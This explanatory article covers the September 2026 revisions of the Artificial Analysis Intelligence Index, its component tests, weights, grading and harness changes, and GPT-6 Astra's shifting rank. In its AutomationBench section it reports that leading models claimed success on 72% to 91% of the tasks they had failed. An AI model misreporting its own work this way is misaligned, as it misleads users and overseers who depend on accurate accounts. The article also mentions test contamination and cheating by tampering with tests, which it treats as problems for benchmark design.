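# The September 2026 revisions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the ranking of GPT-6 Astra

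## The Intelligence Index and its three rankings in September 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a single score for comparing large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The company runs each model through about ten tests, averages the results and publishes the average as a whole number. Between 3 and 7 September 2026, it ranked the leading models on three successive versions of the Index. OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra tied for fifth on the first version, came second on the next, and tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the last. The rankings changed because the company changed the tests and how much each one counted.

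Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron founded Artificial Analysis, which has published the Index since January 2024 and also compares models on price and speed. Its staff run the tests themselves instead of collecting developers' self-reported figures, which makes the company partly independent of the developers. But it also works with them. It tested Fable 5.1 before release with Anthropic's cooperation, as Artificial Analysis (2026) disclosed when it published the model's results on 1 September.

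The company aims the Index at developers choosing a model, but people who follow the industry use it to see which models lead. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) had not yet tried the new model when he quoted its Index result next to OpenAI's own figures in his launch-day post, *GPT‑6 Astra*.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. The Index is a composite benchmark, which combines several benchmarks into one number. This spares readers from comparing ten columns of results for several hundred models. However, two models with the same score can be good at quite different things, and somebody has to decide which benchmarks count. Artificial Analysis acknowledges in its methodology that the Index may not suit every use, but considers it more useful than any other overall comparison of language models. The tests are mostly text and in English, and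 the company measures speech and other languages separately.

### How the score works

The Index is a weighted average. Each component test has a weight, which is the share of the final score that it supplies, and the weights add up to 100%. Artificial Analysis multiplies a model's result on each test by the weight of that test and adds up the products:

Index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a result out of 100 and each w is a weight. In August 2026, for example, a test of command-line work had a weight of 16%. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on it, which contributed 14.6 of the model's 66 points. It scored 47% on a banking test with a weight of 14%, which contributed 6.6. To add one point to its Index score, a model had to gain a little over 6 percentage points on the command-line test, or almost 17 on a test with a weight of 6%.

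Most component results are plain percentages of tasks solved. Office work is harder to mark, because a report or a slide deck has no single right answer, and there the company uses Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Judges (in this case other language models) look at two models' work on the same task and pick the better one. From many such comparisons the company computes a rating for each model, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual scale, model A beats model B with probability

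P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time. On GDPval-AA v2, the main office-work test in August, Artificial Analysis rated Fable 5.1 at 1,853 and Claude Opus 5, also from Anthropic, at 1,824. That lead is worth about 54 wins in 100, and the confidence intervals of the two ratings overlap. To fit a rating into the average, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 thus counts as 50%, and on a test with a weight of 20%, a gain of 100 rating points comes to one point on the Index.

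A test is saturated once the leading models all score near the top. It then no longer separates them and adds roughly the same number of points to each model's total. Tests expected to stay hard for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports that Meta's new model scored 94% on it, so a better model could score at most six points higher.

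Tests can also leak. Developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the web, and if that text includes a test's questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. A developer might also deliberately tune a model to a public test. The usual remedy is a private (or held-out) test set, whose questions or answers the tester keeps from the public. In August 2026, tests with some private material made up 18% of the Index score.

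A model's score also depends on its effort level, which users can now set from low to max to control how much computation the model uses before it answers. Fable 5.1 scored 58 at low effort and 66 at max, where it produced about eleven times as much text. That eight-point difference is larger than the five-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra on launch day. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores from 46 to 53 for Astra's five settings on a slightly later version of the Index. Headline comparisons use each model's highest setting.

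Fable 5.1 was tested at a setting called "max with fallback". Anthropic built safeguards into the model that flag risky requests, and by default the system passes these to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. The practice began with the earlier Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that flagged requests produced a refusal in the programming interface most evaluators used. Evaluators could mark the task as failed or retry it on Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis chose to retry, and Opus 4.8 handled roughly 8% of Fable 5's tasks on the Index.

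The substitutes produced about 4% of the output for Fable 5.1, so its Index score measures the combined performance of Fable 5.1 and the substitutes. That seems reasonable for a guide aimed at developers, who can use the same arrangement, but less satisfying for anyone who wants to know what Fable 5.1 can do by itself.

### The Index up to August 2026

Artificial Analysis has revised the Index often, and in August 2025 it replaced version 2.1 after a single day. Version 4.0, a larger overhaul in January 2026, added tests of office work, factual knowledge and physics, dropped three older tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, and gave equal weight to four categories: agents, coding, general, and scientific reasoning. (An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a file system or a web service.) OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led that version with a score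 of 51, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

Version 4.1 followed on 16 June. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of agentic work from 25% to 34% of the score and replaced three tests with harder editions. It also removed IFBench, an instruction-following test, because it was saturated, leaving nine component tests.

The next change was version 4.1.1, a patch on 6 August that updated the banking test and replaced the models that grade answers on three others. Most scores moved by less than a point, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but the leaders' scores seem to have moved more. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported version 4.1 scores of 61 for Claude Opus 5, 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By 1 September, each score was two points higher.

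The patch did not touch the weights, so those of version 4.1 still applied when Astra arrived:

| Component test (version 4.1.1) | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce office documents and other work files for tasks from 44 occupations; Elo rating, with human experts set at 1,000 | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete 89 tasks through a computer's command line, in areas such as software engineering and security | 16% |
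| τ³-Banking | Handle customer requests at a simulated bank, using the bank's tools | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard expert-written questions from many academic fields | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or decline when unsure | 12% (accuracy 8%, non-hallucination 4%) |
| SciCode | Write Python programs that solve scientific problems step by step | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer advanced multiple-choice science questions | 6% |
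| AA-LCR | Answer questions that require reasoning across long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 6% |

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the Index average. The first is accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The second is 100% minus the hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy the company had measured, 67.2%, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, so accuracy added 5.4 points to its Index score and the second component added only about one.

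Three tests (GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking) made up half of the score in version 4.1.1. That version already mostly measured practical work, and the September revisions pushed the index further in that direction.

### Three rankings in five days

Other models already had high scores when OpenAI launched Astra. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis had given Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had given any model. Muse Spark 1.3 followed a day later and scored 62 at max effort, a setting Meta offered only to partners in a limited preview.

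OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a small group of organizations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow over the next few days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it the smartest model in the world and reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The model cost the same per unit of text as Fable 5.1, and Willison took it to be OpenAI's answer to that model. On the Index, though, it scored 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Fable 5.1.

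Press reports described this as joint fifth place, while the company's page for Astra put it at number 8 of 202 on launch day. The two ranks are compatible because they were counted differently. If each model is counted once, at its best setting, Astra shares fifth place at 61 with Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6, behind Fable 5.1 (66), Opus 5 (63), Fable 5 (62) and Muse Spark 1.3 (62).

Artificial Analysis counts every effort level as a separate model. This adds one known entry above Astra, Fable 5.1 at its second-highest setting (65), and two at 61, which are lower settings of Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Five entries then score higher than Astra, and four have the same rounded score. Depending on the unrounded scores, Astra could rank anywhere from sixth to tenth among these entries, a range that includes eighth. The total is 202, rather than the 643 models listed at the time, because Artificial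 Analysis compares a proprietary model only with others in its price range, according to its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Here, that range is above $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.2 on 4 September, the day after the launch. This version dropped GPQA Diamond and added two tests, one of long office projects and one of reading professional documents. Fable 5.1 still led. Astra was now second, four points ahead of Sol, after the two had tied the day before. The press reported scores of 57 for Fable 5.1 and 55 for Astra.

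Version 4.3, released on 7 September, has harder command-line tasks and replaces the banking test with a test of business workflows. On this version, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 and Astra both at 53.

| Model (setting) | Developer | Version 4.1.1 (in use on 3 September) | Version 4.2 (4 September) | Version 4.3 (7 September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback) | Anthropic | 66 | 57* | 53 |
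| GPT-6 Astra (max) | OpenAI | 61 | 55* | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | Anthropic | 63 | – | 51 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | Meta | 62 | – | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | OpenAI | 61 | about 51† | 47 |

\* Known only from press reports.
† Calculated from Astra's reported 55 and the four-point lead over Sol that Artificial Analysis announced.

Every model's score fell because the revised tests were harder, not because the models got worse. Some models lost more points than others, which affects the ranking. From version 4.1.1 to version 4.3, Fable 5.1 dropped 13 points, Muse Spark 1.3 and Sol each dropped 14, and Astra dropped only 8.

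Astra tied Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on version 4.3 of the index. Some accounts mistakenly place the tie on version 4.2, where Astra had closed most of the gap but Fable 5.1 still led alone. The two revisions are easy to confuse because they came three days apart, and because Artificial Analysis rewrote its original launch article around the new result on 9 September, under the heading *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The rewritten article reports that Astra gained six points over Sol. It omits that the company first reported no gain, but Willison's post preserves the earlier wording.

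"Level" is also approximate here. The company rounds its scores, so two models listed at 53 can differ by almost a full point, and Fable 5.1 also scored 53 at its second-highest effort setting. The shared lead lasted until the autumn. On version 5 of the Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 27 October, Astra scored 57, one point behind Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5. By 17 November, when Artificial Analysis published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), successors to the two September leaders held the top places, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

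## Version 4.2: new knowledge-work and document tests, and more private data

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis gave a quarter of the Index's weight to two new tests, AA-Briefcase for long office projects and GDP.pdf for professional documents, and changed the weight of every test it kept. It made room mostly by cutting the combined weight of GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking from 50% to 25%.

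| Component test | Weight in 4.1.1 | Weight in 4.2 | Private material | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | All tasks, files and rubrics | Judge models |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 10% | None | Judge models |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 10% | None | Test scripts |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | 5% | None | Mainly database checks |
| SciCode | 8% | 10% | None | Test scripts |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | None | Judge model |
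| CritPt | 6% | 10% | Solutions | Grading server |
| AA-Omniscience | 12% (accuracy 8%, non-hallucination 4%) | 15% (accuracy 10%, non-hallucination 5%) | Most questions | Judge model |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | None | Judge model |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 5% | None | Judge model |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – | None | Matching of answer letters |

The company presented the new version as closer to real-world use. Its tasks became longer and messier, but tests of practical work, including the two new ones, still made up half of the score.

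### AA-Briefcase

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) is dated 18 June, two days after version 4.1 and eleven weeks before the test entered the Index, so the test existed well before Astra came out.

It has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, one each in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Specialists from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months writing them. Each project runs over several weeks, with up to five tasks a week. The projects include nearly 2,000 source files, among them exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of this material is contradictory.

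For each task, a model gets a description of the job, an overview of the project and the files for that week. It works in an offline sandbox (a sealed-off computer), where it can run commands and code for up to 500 turns. It must submit finished files, such as a financial model or a board presentation, named exactly as specified.

"Multi-week" refers to the length of the project in the scenario. Models do each task separately, and in June, Claude Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per task. Models never see their own earlier work, but for later weeks they may get a standard version of the earlier results, the same for every model. This setup is fair because an early mistake cannot affect later tasks, but it doesn't test whether a model can build on its own work for weeks without going astray, which matters in real projects.

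Judge models grade the files in two ways. They check them against a rubric of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the work uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusion. They also compare pairs of submissions for the same task, once on the quality of the analysis and once on presentation. Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into simulated matches between models, then combines these with the two sets of comparisons into one Elo rating.

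The rubric judge has access to the submitted files but not the sources behind them. Under Artificial Analysis's published grading instructions, the judge should accept a citation that is present, specific and well-formed, even if it cannot open the source. A made-up reference could therefore pass unless another check covers the same fact.

The rubric panel consists of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same model always decides a given check, without a vote from the other two. This keeps the results of tested models comparable, but a judge's errors go uncorrected. The company uses several judges to limit any bias toward a judge's own model family. If any bias remains, it would favor the three developers with a model on the panel over those without one, such as Meta and SpaceXAI.

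Presentation also earns points by itself. In June, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had the two highest presentation ratings, and they inspected rendered images of their files about 21 and 12 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did. It seems reasonable to reward checking a document before sending it, since that is part of office work. But a good-looking slide deck can win its presentation comparisons even if its conclusion is wrong.

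All the models did badly on the strictest measure, the share of tasks on which a model passed every rubric check. Fable 5, which led the June results at a cost of more than $31 per task, did so on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Even the stronger models passed only about 40% of the checks that needed evidence from five or more files, compared with about 55% of those that needed only the prompt. *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, opened with the 3% figure.

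The Index doesn't reflect that 3% because it uses the Elo rating, which only measures models relative to each other. The company sets the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000, which the Index formula converts to 25%. A model rated 1,650 gets 57.5%, however few tasks it completes in full. The rating has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the Index.

### GDP.pdf and the all-pass rule

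Surge AI, a company that builds benchmarks and also does training work for model developers, released GDP.pdf in April 2026. Professionals in ten fields contributed documents and questions from their own jobs (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, *GDP.pdf*, 2026). The test has 100 questions about PDFs totaling 4,592 pages. In the Index version, a model gets one document and one question, and writes a single answer without tools or web access.

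The correct answer often depends on a small detail in the documents. One task is to list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. The dates are in a table spanning several pages, but a footnote changes Mastercard's date and removes it from the top five. Most models ignored the footnote. Another task is about drilling holes in titanium-alloy pipe. Every model recommended brad-point bits, which is sensible general advice, but the attached document advises against them for this job.

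Each question has a rubric, and the rubrics contain 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per question. A judge model marks every criterion as met or not met. The Index then uses the all-pass rate, under which an answer scores 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Write g = 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and g = 0 for one that it misses. The score of an answer with K criteria is then

p = g₁ × g₂ × … × g_K

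and the all-pass rate is the average of p over all answers. A single zero makes the whole product zero.

Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* gives the example of a question about Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a group of inherited connective tissue disorders. The model had to use a research review to identify which subtypes are associated with mutations in a particular gene and how to tell them apart. Gemini 3.5 Flash named the right subtype, its genetic cause and its main symptoms, but failed one criterion by listing a related syndrome as a separate subtype. It met 10 of the 11 criteria (91%) but scored zero.

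A model can meet most of the criteria and still fail most questions. If it had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all 13 on about 25% of questions (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). At 95% per criterion, it would meet all 13 on about half.

In figures from Surge AI, GPT-5.5 met 77% of the criteria on average and passed 25% of the tasks. The same calculation would predict a pass rate of about 3%, because it treats misses as independent. In practice, the model evidently gets some tasks entirely right and misses several criteria on others, and short rubrics are also easier to meet in full. The rule can also change the order of models. Claude Opus 4.8 met slightly more criteria than GPT-5.5 (76.9% against 76.8%) but passed 23% of the tasks, so it ranked lower.

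Garre and colleagues defend this strict rule by arguing that anyone who automates document work needs to know what a model gets right every time. Their argument is persuasive for an insurance claim, where one missed exclusion can reverse the answer, but less so for the Ehlers–Danlos answer, which many readers would have found useful.

The scores are also low because Surge kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a major error on it. Garre and colleagues acknowledge that the pass rates therefore describe performance on deliberately difficult questions, not on document work in general. The selection could also favor newer models, which were not used in the screening. Surge drew its screening models from a wider pool so that the questions would not depend on any one model's weaknesses.

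Artificial Analysis runs the test differently from Surge. Surge sends the original PDF to the developer's own document-reading feature. Artificial Analysis wants to compare the models and not the products around them, so it extracts the text itself and sends it to the model, along with page images if the model accepts them. It also uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, while Surge uses Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% in Surge's July results and 28.2% on the version in the Index.

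The judge is given the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the PDF, so it cannot detect a mistake in the rubric or a false statement in the answer that no criterion covers. The all-pass rule also magnifies the judge's own mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a question with 13 criteria would fail about 12% of the time. Artificial Analysis has each model attempt every question five times, which evens out random errors but not those caused by a criterion that the judge consistently misreads.

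### The removal of GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs score 65%, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access. By early autumn, the three highest scores the company had measured were 96.3% and 96.1%, for two settings of Astra, and 95.3%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

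The test was saturated. Each question counts for about half a percentage point, so roughly two questions separated the first of these results from the third. A score of 96% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.96 × 0.04 / 198), or about 1.4 points, which is larger than the gap. The effect on the Index was even smaller. At a weight of 6%, a score of 96% contributed 5.8 points and 90% contributed 5.4.

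The case for removing the test was strong, and the company still runs it and reports the results separately. But unlike the new tests, it can be marked with very little judgment, because a short program looks for the letter of the chosen answer. Judge models marked the tests that supplied 50% of the score in version 4.1.1 and 65% in version 4.2. The version 4.2 figure counts τ³-Banking among the tests marked by programs, because its results depend mainly on the state of the simulated bank's database.

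### Repairs to the grading

Artificial Analysis also fixed the grading of four tests. AA-LCR, the test of reasoning across long documents, has 100 questions, and the company corrected errors and ambiguities in 16 of its answer keys. A judge model compares each answer with the official one, so it marks a right answer wrong when the key is wrong. At the old weight of 6%, the 16 keys could have lowered the Index score of a model that answered every question correctly by almost one point.

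The patch of 6 August had not fixed this, because it gave AA-LCR a more capable judge but left the errors in the answer key. Version 4.2 also added clearer grading instructions. Scores on the corrected test, AA-LCR v1.1, are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

SciCode's grader runs a model's Python code and checks the results. It used to stop any script that took longer than 60 seconds, so correct code could fail if the calculation was slow. The company raised the limit to 300 seconds, ran each script in isolation and regraded the test. The change matters a little more because SciCode's weight also rose from 8% to 10%.

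The third repair was to the Elo ratings of GDPval-AA v2 and AA-Briefcase. Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so the scale needs an anchor, which is a reference point with a fixed rating. GDPval-AA v2 had used human experts as its anchor, with a rating of 1,000. For version 4.2, the company re-anchored both tests and changed how it samples comparisons, to keep ratings more stable as new models are added. It did not name the new anchor for GDPval-AA v2 in its announcement.

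Stability matters because the Index uses ratings that Artificial Analysis freezes when it adds each model. If the scale then drifts upward by 100 points, GDPval-AA v2, at its new weight of 10%, gives a later model half a point more on the Index than an equally good earlier one. A one-time shift in all the ratings would not cause this problem, since it would move every model equally.

### What private tests protect, and what they hide

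The company announced that private, held-out test sets now made up 40% of the Index, double the figure in version 4.1. The earlier share was 18%, so the share slightly more than doubled. The 40% consists of AA-Briefcase (15%), AA-Omniscience (15%) and CritPt (10%). Of the 22 added percentage points, 15 came from AA-Briefcase and seven from giving more weight to private tests already in the Index.

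The tests counted as private are secret to different degrees. The company has published none of the scored AA-Briefcase tasks. It had published 600 of the original 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions as a sample. CritPt's physics problems are open to developers, and only the solutions are secret. Labs and researchers need approval to use the official server that grades answers. Keeping the solutions secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but a developer could still pay physicists to solve the problems and then train a model on their work.

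GDPval-AA v2 uses 220 office-work tasks that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) released publicly in *GDPval*. They work at OpenAI, whose models the Index ranks, and any developer can practice on the tasks. Artificial Analysis halved that test's weight and added AA-Briefcase, which moved much of the office-work score to tasks that developers cannot download. A high score on these private tasks is better evidence of general ability than a high score on public ones.

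Developers can still do some tuning for private tests. Artificial Analysis has released a fifth AA-Briefcase project as an unscored sample, along with its grading prompts and the software that runs the models, so developers can practice on similar tasks and learn what the judges reward. To run a private test on a model through a developer's API, Artificial Analysis also has to send the task material to that developer or to a company hosting the model. The answers stay secret, but whether the questions do depends on how those companies handle the requests.

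The drawback of private data is that nobody outside Artificial Analysis can rerun a test such as AA-Briefcase to check the results. The research group Epoch AI did this kind of check with GPQA Diamond, which is public, by running it on one model per developer and comparing the scores with the developers' own. Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8%. Meta had reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, and Epoch measured 67%. Both differences were within the margin of error, which is a reason to trust the published scores.

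Mistakes are also harder to find in private tests. AA-LCR is public and has only 100 questions, yet it still had 16 faulty or ambiguous answer keys for months. The private tests may have similar faults, but outsiders must rely on Artificial Analysis to find and report them. The company also wrote two of the private tests, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which supply 30% of the score in version 4.2. It runs the models on these tests and decides how much the results count.

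On balance, using more private data seems right for a ranking that developers have a commercial interest in topping. Artificial Analysis has no model of its own in the ranking, and it publishes its methods in unusual detail. An outside audit with access to the private tasks would address much of the objection to them.

GDP.pdf was an odd choice for a version that used more private data, because anyone can download its documents, questions and marking criteria. Version 4.2 gave it 10% of the score. Developers already knew about the test, and Surge AI pointed out that Anthropic had cited it in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. There is no sign that any developer trained on it, but a private test would have removed the question. Surge was more careful with its next benchmark, *GDP.xlsx*, which covers spreadsheets. It released three of the 70 tasks and held back the other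 67 to protect the results from contamination (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026). Artificial Analysis halved the weight of GDP.pdf to 5% in version 5.

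## Version 4.3: harder terminal tasks and business workflows

On 7 September, Artificial Analysis replaced two tests that together made up 15% of the Index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 took over the 10% weight of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and AutomationBench-AA took over the 5% weight of τ³-Banking. Every other test kept its weight.

| Category | Component test | Weight | Private material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (30%) | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Yes |
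| | GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | No |
| | AutomationBench-AA (new) | 5% | Yes |
| Coding (20%) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (new) | 10% | No |
| | SciCode | 10% | No |
| General (30%) | AA-Omniscience | 15% (accuracy 10%, non-hallucination 5%) | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | 10% | No |
| | AA-LCR v1.1 | 5% | No |
| Scientific reasoning (20%) | Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | No |
| | CritPt | 10% | Yes |

The four category weights therefore stayed the same. The share of private tests rose from 40% to 45% because a private test replaced a public one. The company also made a small change to GDP.pdf, shrinking page images in more cases so that fewer exceed the size limits of developers' interfaces.

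### From Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0

Researchers at Stanford University and the nonprofit Laude Institute develop Terminal-Bench, the Index's command-line test, with outside contributors. In a typical task, the agent gets a written instruction, a deadline and a container, which is an isolated computing environment with the necessary files. It reads the files, runs commands and produces a result, such as a repaired program, a database snapshot, a 3D design or a formal proof. The testing software copies this result to a separate container and runs the task's tests there, which makes it harder for an agent to cheat by tampering with them. An attempt passes only if the result passes every test.

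The leading models were close to the maximum score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%. Most of the added difficulty came with version 3.0, which the Index skipped. Its developers released it in July with 74 tasks, and the best model at the time solved about 34% of them. The new tasks also separated models better. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 percentage points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0.

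Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed in August and was mostly maintenance. Its team fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Of the eight, two were saturated, two had public solutions, two led models to refuse, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The new major version number means only that testers must rerun their models.

Fixing faulty benchmark tasks can raise scores without changing the ranking much. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the order of the 19 agents compared.

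The team also reset the limits on time and computing power for each task. It first ran the tasks with far more of both than they needed, then chose limits that would not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit. On version 2.1, Artificial Analysis had allowed two hours, or longer if the task specified it. The company also changed its cap on each attempt from 250 rounds to 500 steps, although a round could include several actions. With looser limits, fewer attempts fail because the computer is slow or runs out of memory.

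Artificial Analysis runs all 66 tasks three times and reports the average pass rate:

Score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₆₆) / (3 × 66)

Each c is the number of successful attempts at one task, from 0 to 3. Each success in the 198 attempts adds about half a percentage point to the test score and 0.05 points to the Index.

Tasks are repeated because an agent's results vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at software repair tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a pass rate based on a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run was used. Averaging three runs reduces this noise but can't make up for the small number of tasks. A single task that one model always solves and another never does still accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the difference between their scores.

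The harder test still separates models. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed a top score of 67.2%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The change of harness

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to turn that text into commands, run them and send back the output. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis switched from a harness called Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent, which it described as minimal and model-agnostic.

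Terminus 2 gives the model a live terminal session. The model sends keystrokes, so it can scroll, use menus and keep programs open, according to *Terminus-2* in the documentation for Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench. When the record of the work nearly fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the harness has the model summarize the record, write questions about anything missing from the summary, and answer them from the full record. The model then continues from this shortened version.

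Mini-SWE-agent is much simpler, with a core of about 100 lines of Python. It runs every command separately, so changing folders in one command does not affect the next, and it adds each step to a single record, according to its developers at SWE-agent. It does not summarize this record, so the model's input always includes everything it has done. By default, it stops any command after 30 seconds, so longer computations have to run in the background.

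The same model can do better in one harness than in the other. An interactive program, such as a text editor, is easy to operate with keystrokes but awkward with separate commands. A summary can omit a detail that the model needs later, while a full record can be too long for a small context window. A model may also have been trained more on one way of working.

The effect can be large. Terminal-Bench lists six models that ran version 2.1 both in Terminus 2 and in their own developer's coding tool:

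| Model | Developer's own harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% |

Each result has a margin of error of two to three points. Five of the models scored higher in their developer's harness than in Terminus 2, but Gemini 3 Pro scored eight points lower. The choice of harness can also change the order of the models. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 when each ran in its developer's harness, and lower in Terminus 2, though both gaps are too small to be sure of.

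Version 4.0 shows similar signs. *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a results page from Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, lists Astra at 58.2% in Codex and Fable 5.1 at 57.9% in Claude Code. Artificial Analysis measured a seven-point lead for Astra in mini-SWE-agent. The harness is a likely reason for the difference, but other settings may have differed too.

Using one plain harness for every model is a sensible way to compare the models themselves. SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, has a separate ranking based on mini-SWE-agent for this purpose. The switch mainly made the setup simpler, since Terminus 2 was also the same for every model. The results are a weaker guide to coding products, which pair a model with its developer's harness. Artificial Analysis ranks such pairs in a separate Coding Agent Index.

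The company changed the tasks, the limits and the harness at once, so comparing a model's scores on versions 2.1 and 4.0 can't separate the effect of each change.

### τ³-Banking

Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, developed τ³-Banking, the test removed from the Index. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the tested model plays the bank's agent. The agent can search 698 documents about products and procedures. Some of its tools appear only in these documents, so it has to find the right document before it can use them.

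An average task requires about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the bank's rules and the customer's transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead.

Artificial Analysis had updated this test only a month earlier, in a patch on 6 August, with newer versions of the tasks and a better grader. The new grader fixed errors in marking agents that had recovered from a setback. The update is still of some use because the company continues to run the test on new models and reports the results separately.

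Artificial Analysis removed the test because it wanted a broader range of business workflows and another private test set. Saturation wasn't the reason, since Fable 5.1 had scored only 47%. The test was the only one in the Index that required a model to hold a conversation, although the customer was simulated.

### AutomationBench-AA

The replacement comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects web applications so that an event in one can trigger an action in another. Shepard and Salimans (2026) point out in *AutomationBench* that each τ³-Banking task stays within one application, while office work often involves several. A single task in their test may require a simulated customer database, spreadsheet, inbox and messaging service.

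The agent gets one instruction and cannot ask anyone for help. It has to search for the right API endpoints, the addresses software uses to read or change an application's data. It also has to find and follow the company's rules, despite outdated entries, near-identical names and misleading emails.

Programs check the data that the agent leaves behind and ignore what it reports about its work. This precaution is useful because, in April, three leading models reported success in 72% to 91% of the tasks they failed. But unlike a judge model, the programs look for exact text, so they could reject an email that gives the right amount in an unexpected format.

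Zapier based the tasks on patterns in its customers' workflows and used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to help generate them. Shepard and Salimans acknowledge that they could not review every task by hand. To check that the tasks were solvable, they gave models hints about which endpoints to use. With these hints, even small models scored around 80% to 100%.

Artificial Analysis runs 657 tasks that Zapier keeps private, covering finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. Each model attempts every task once, with up to 50 turns. Artificial Analysis published its first results on 6 July in *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), two months before the test entered the Index.

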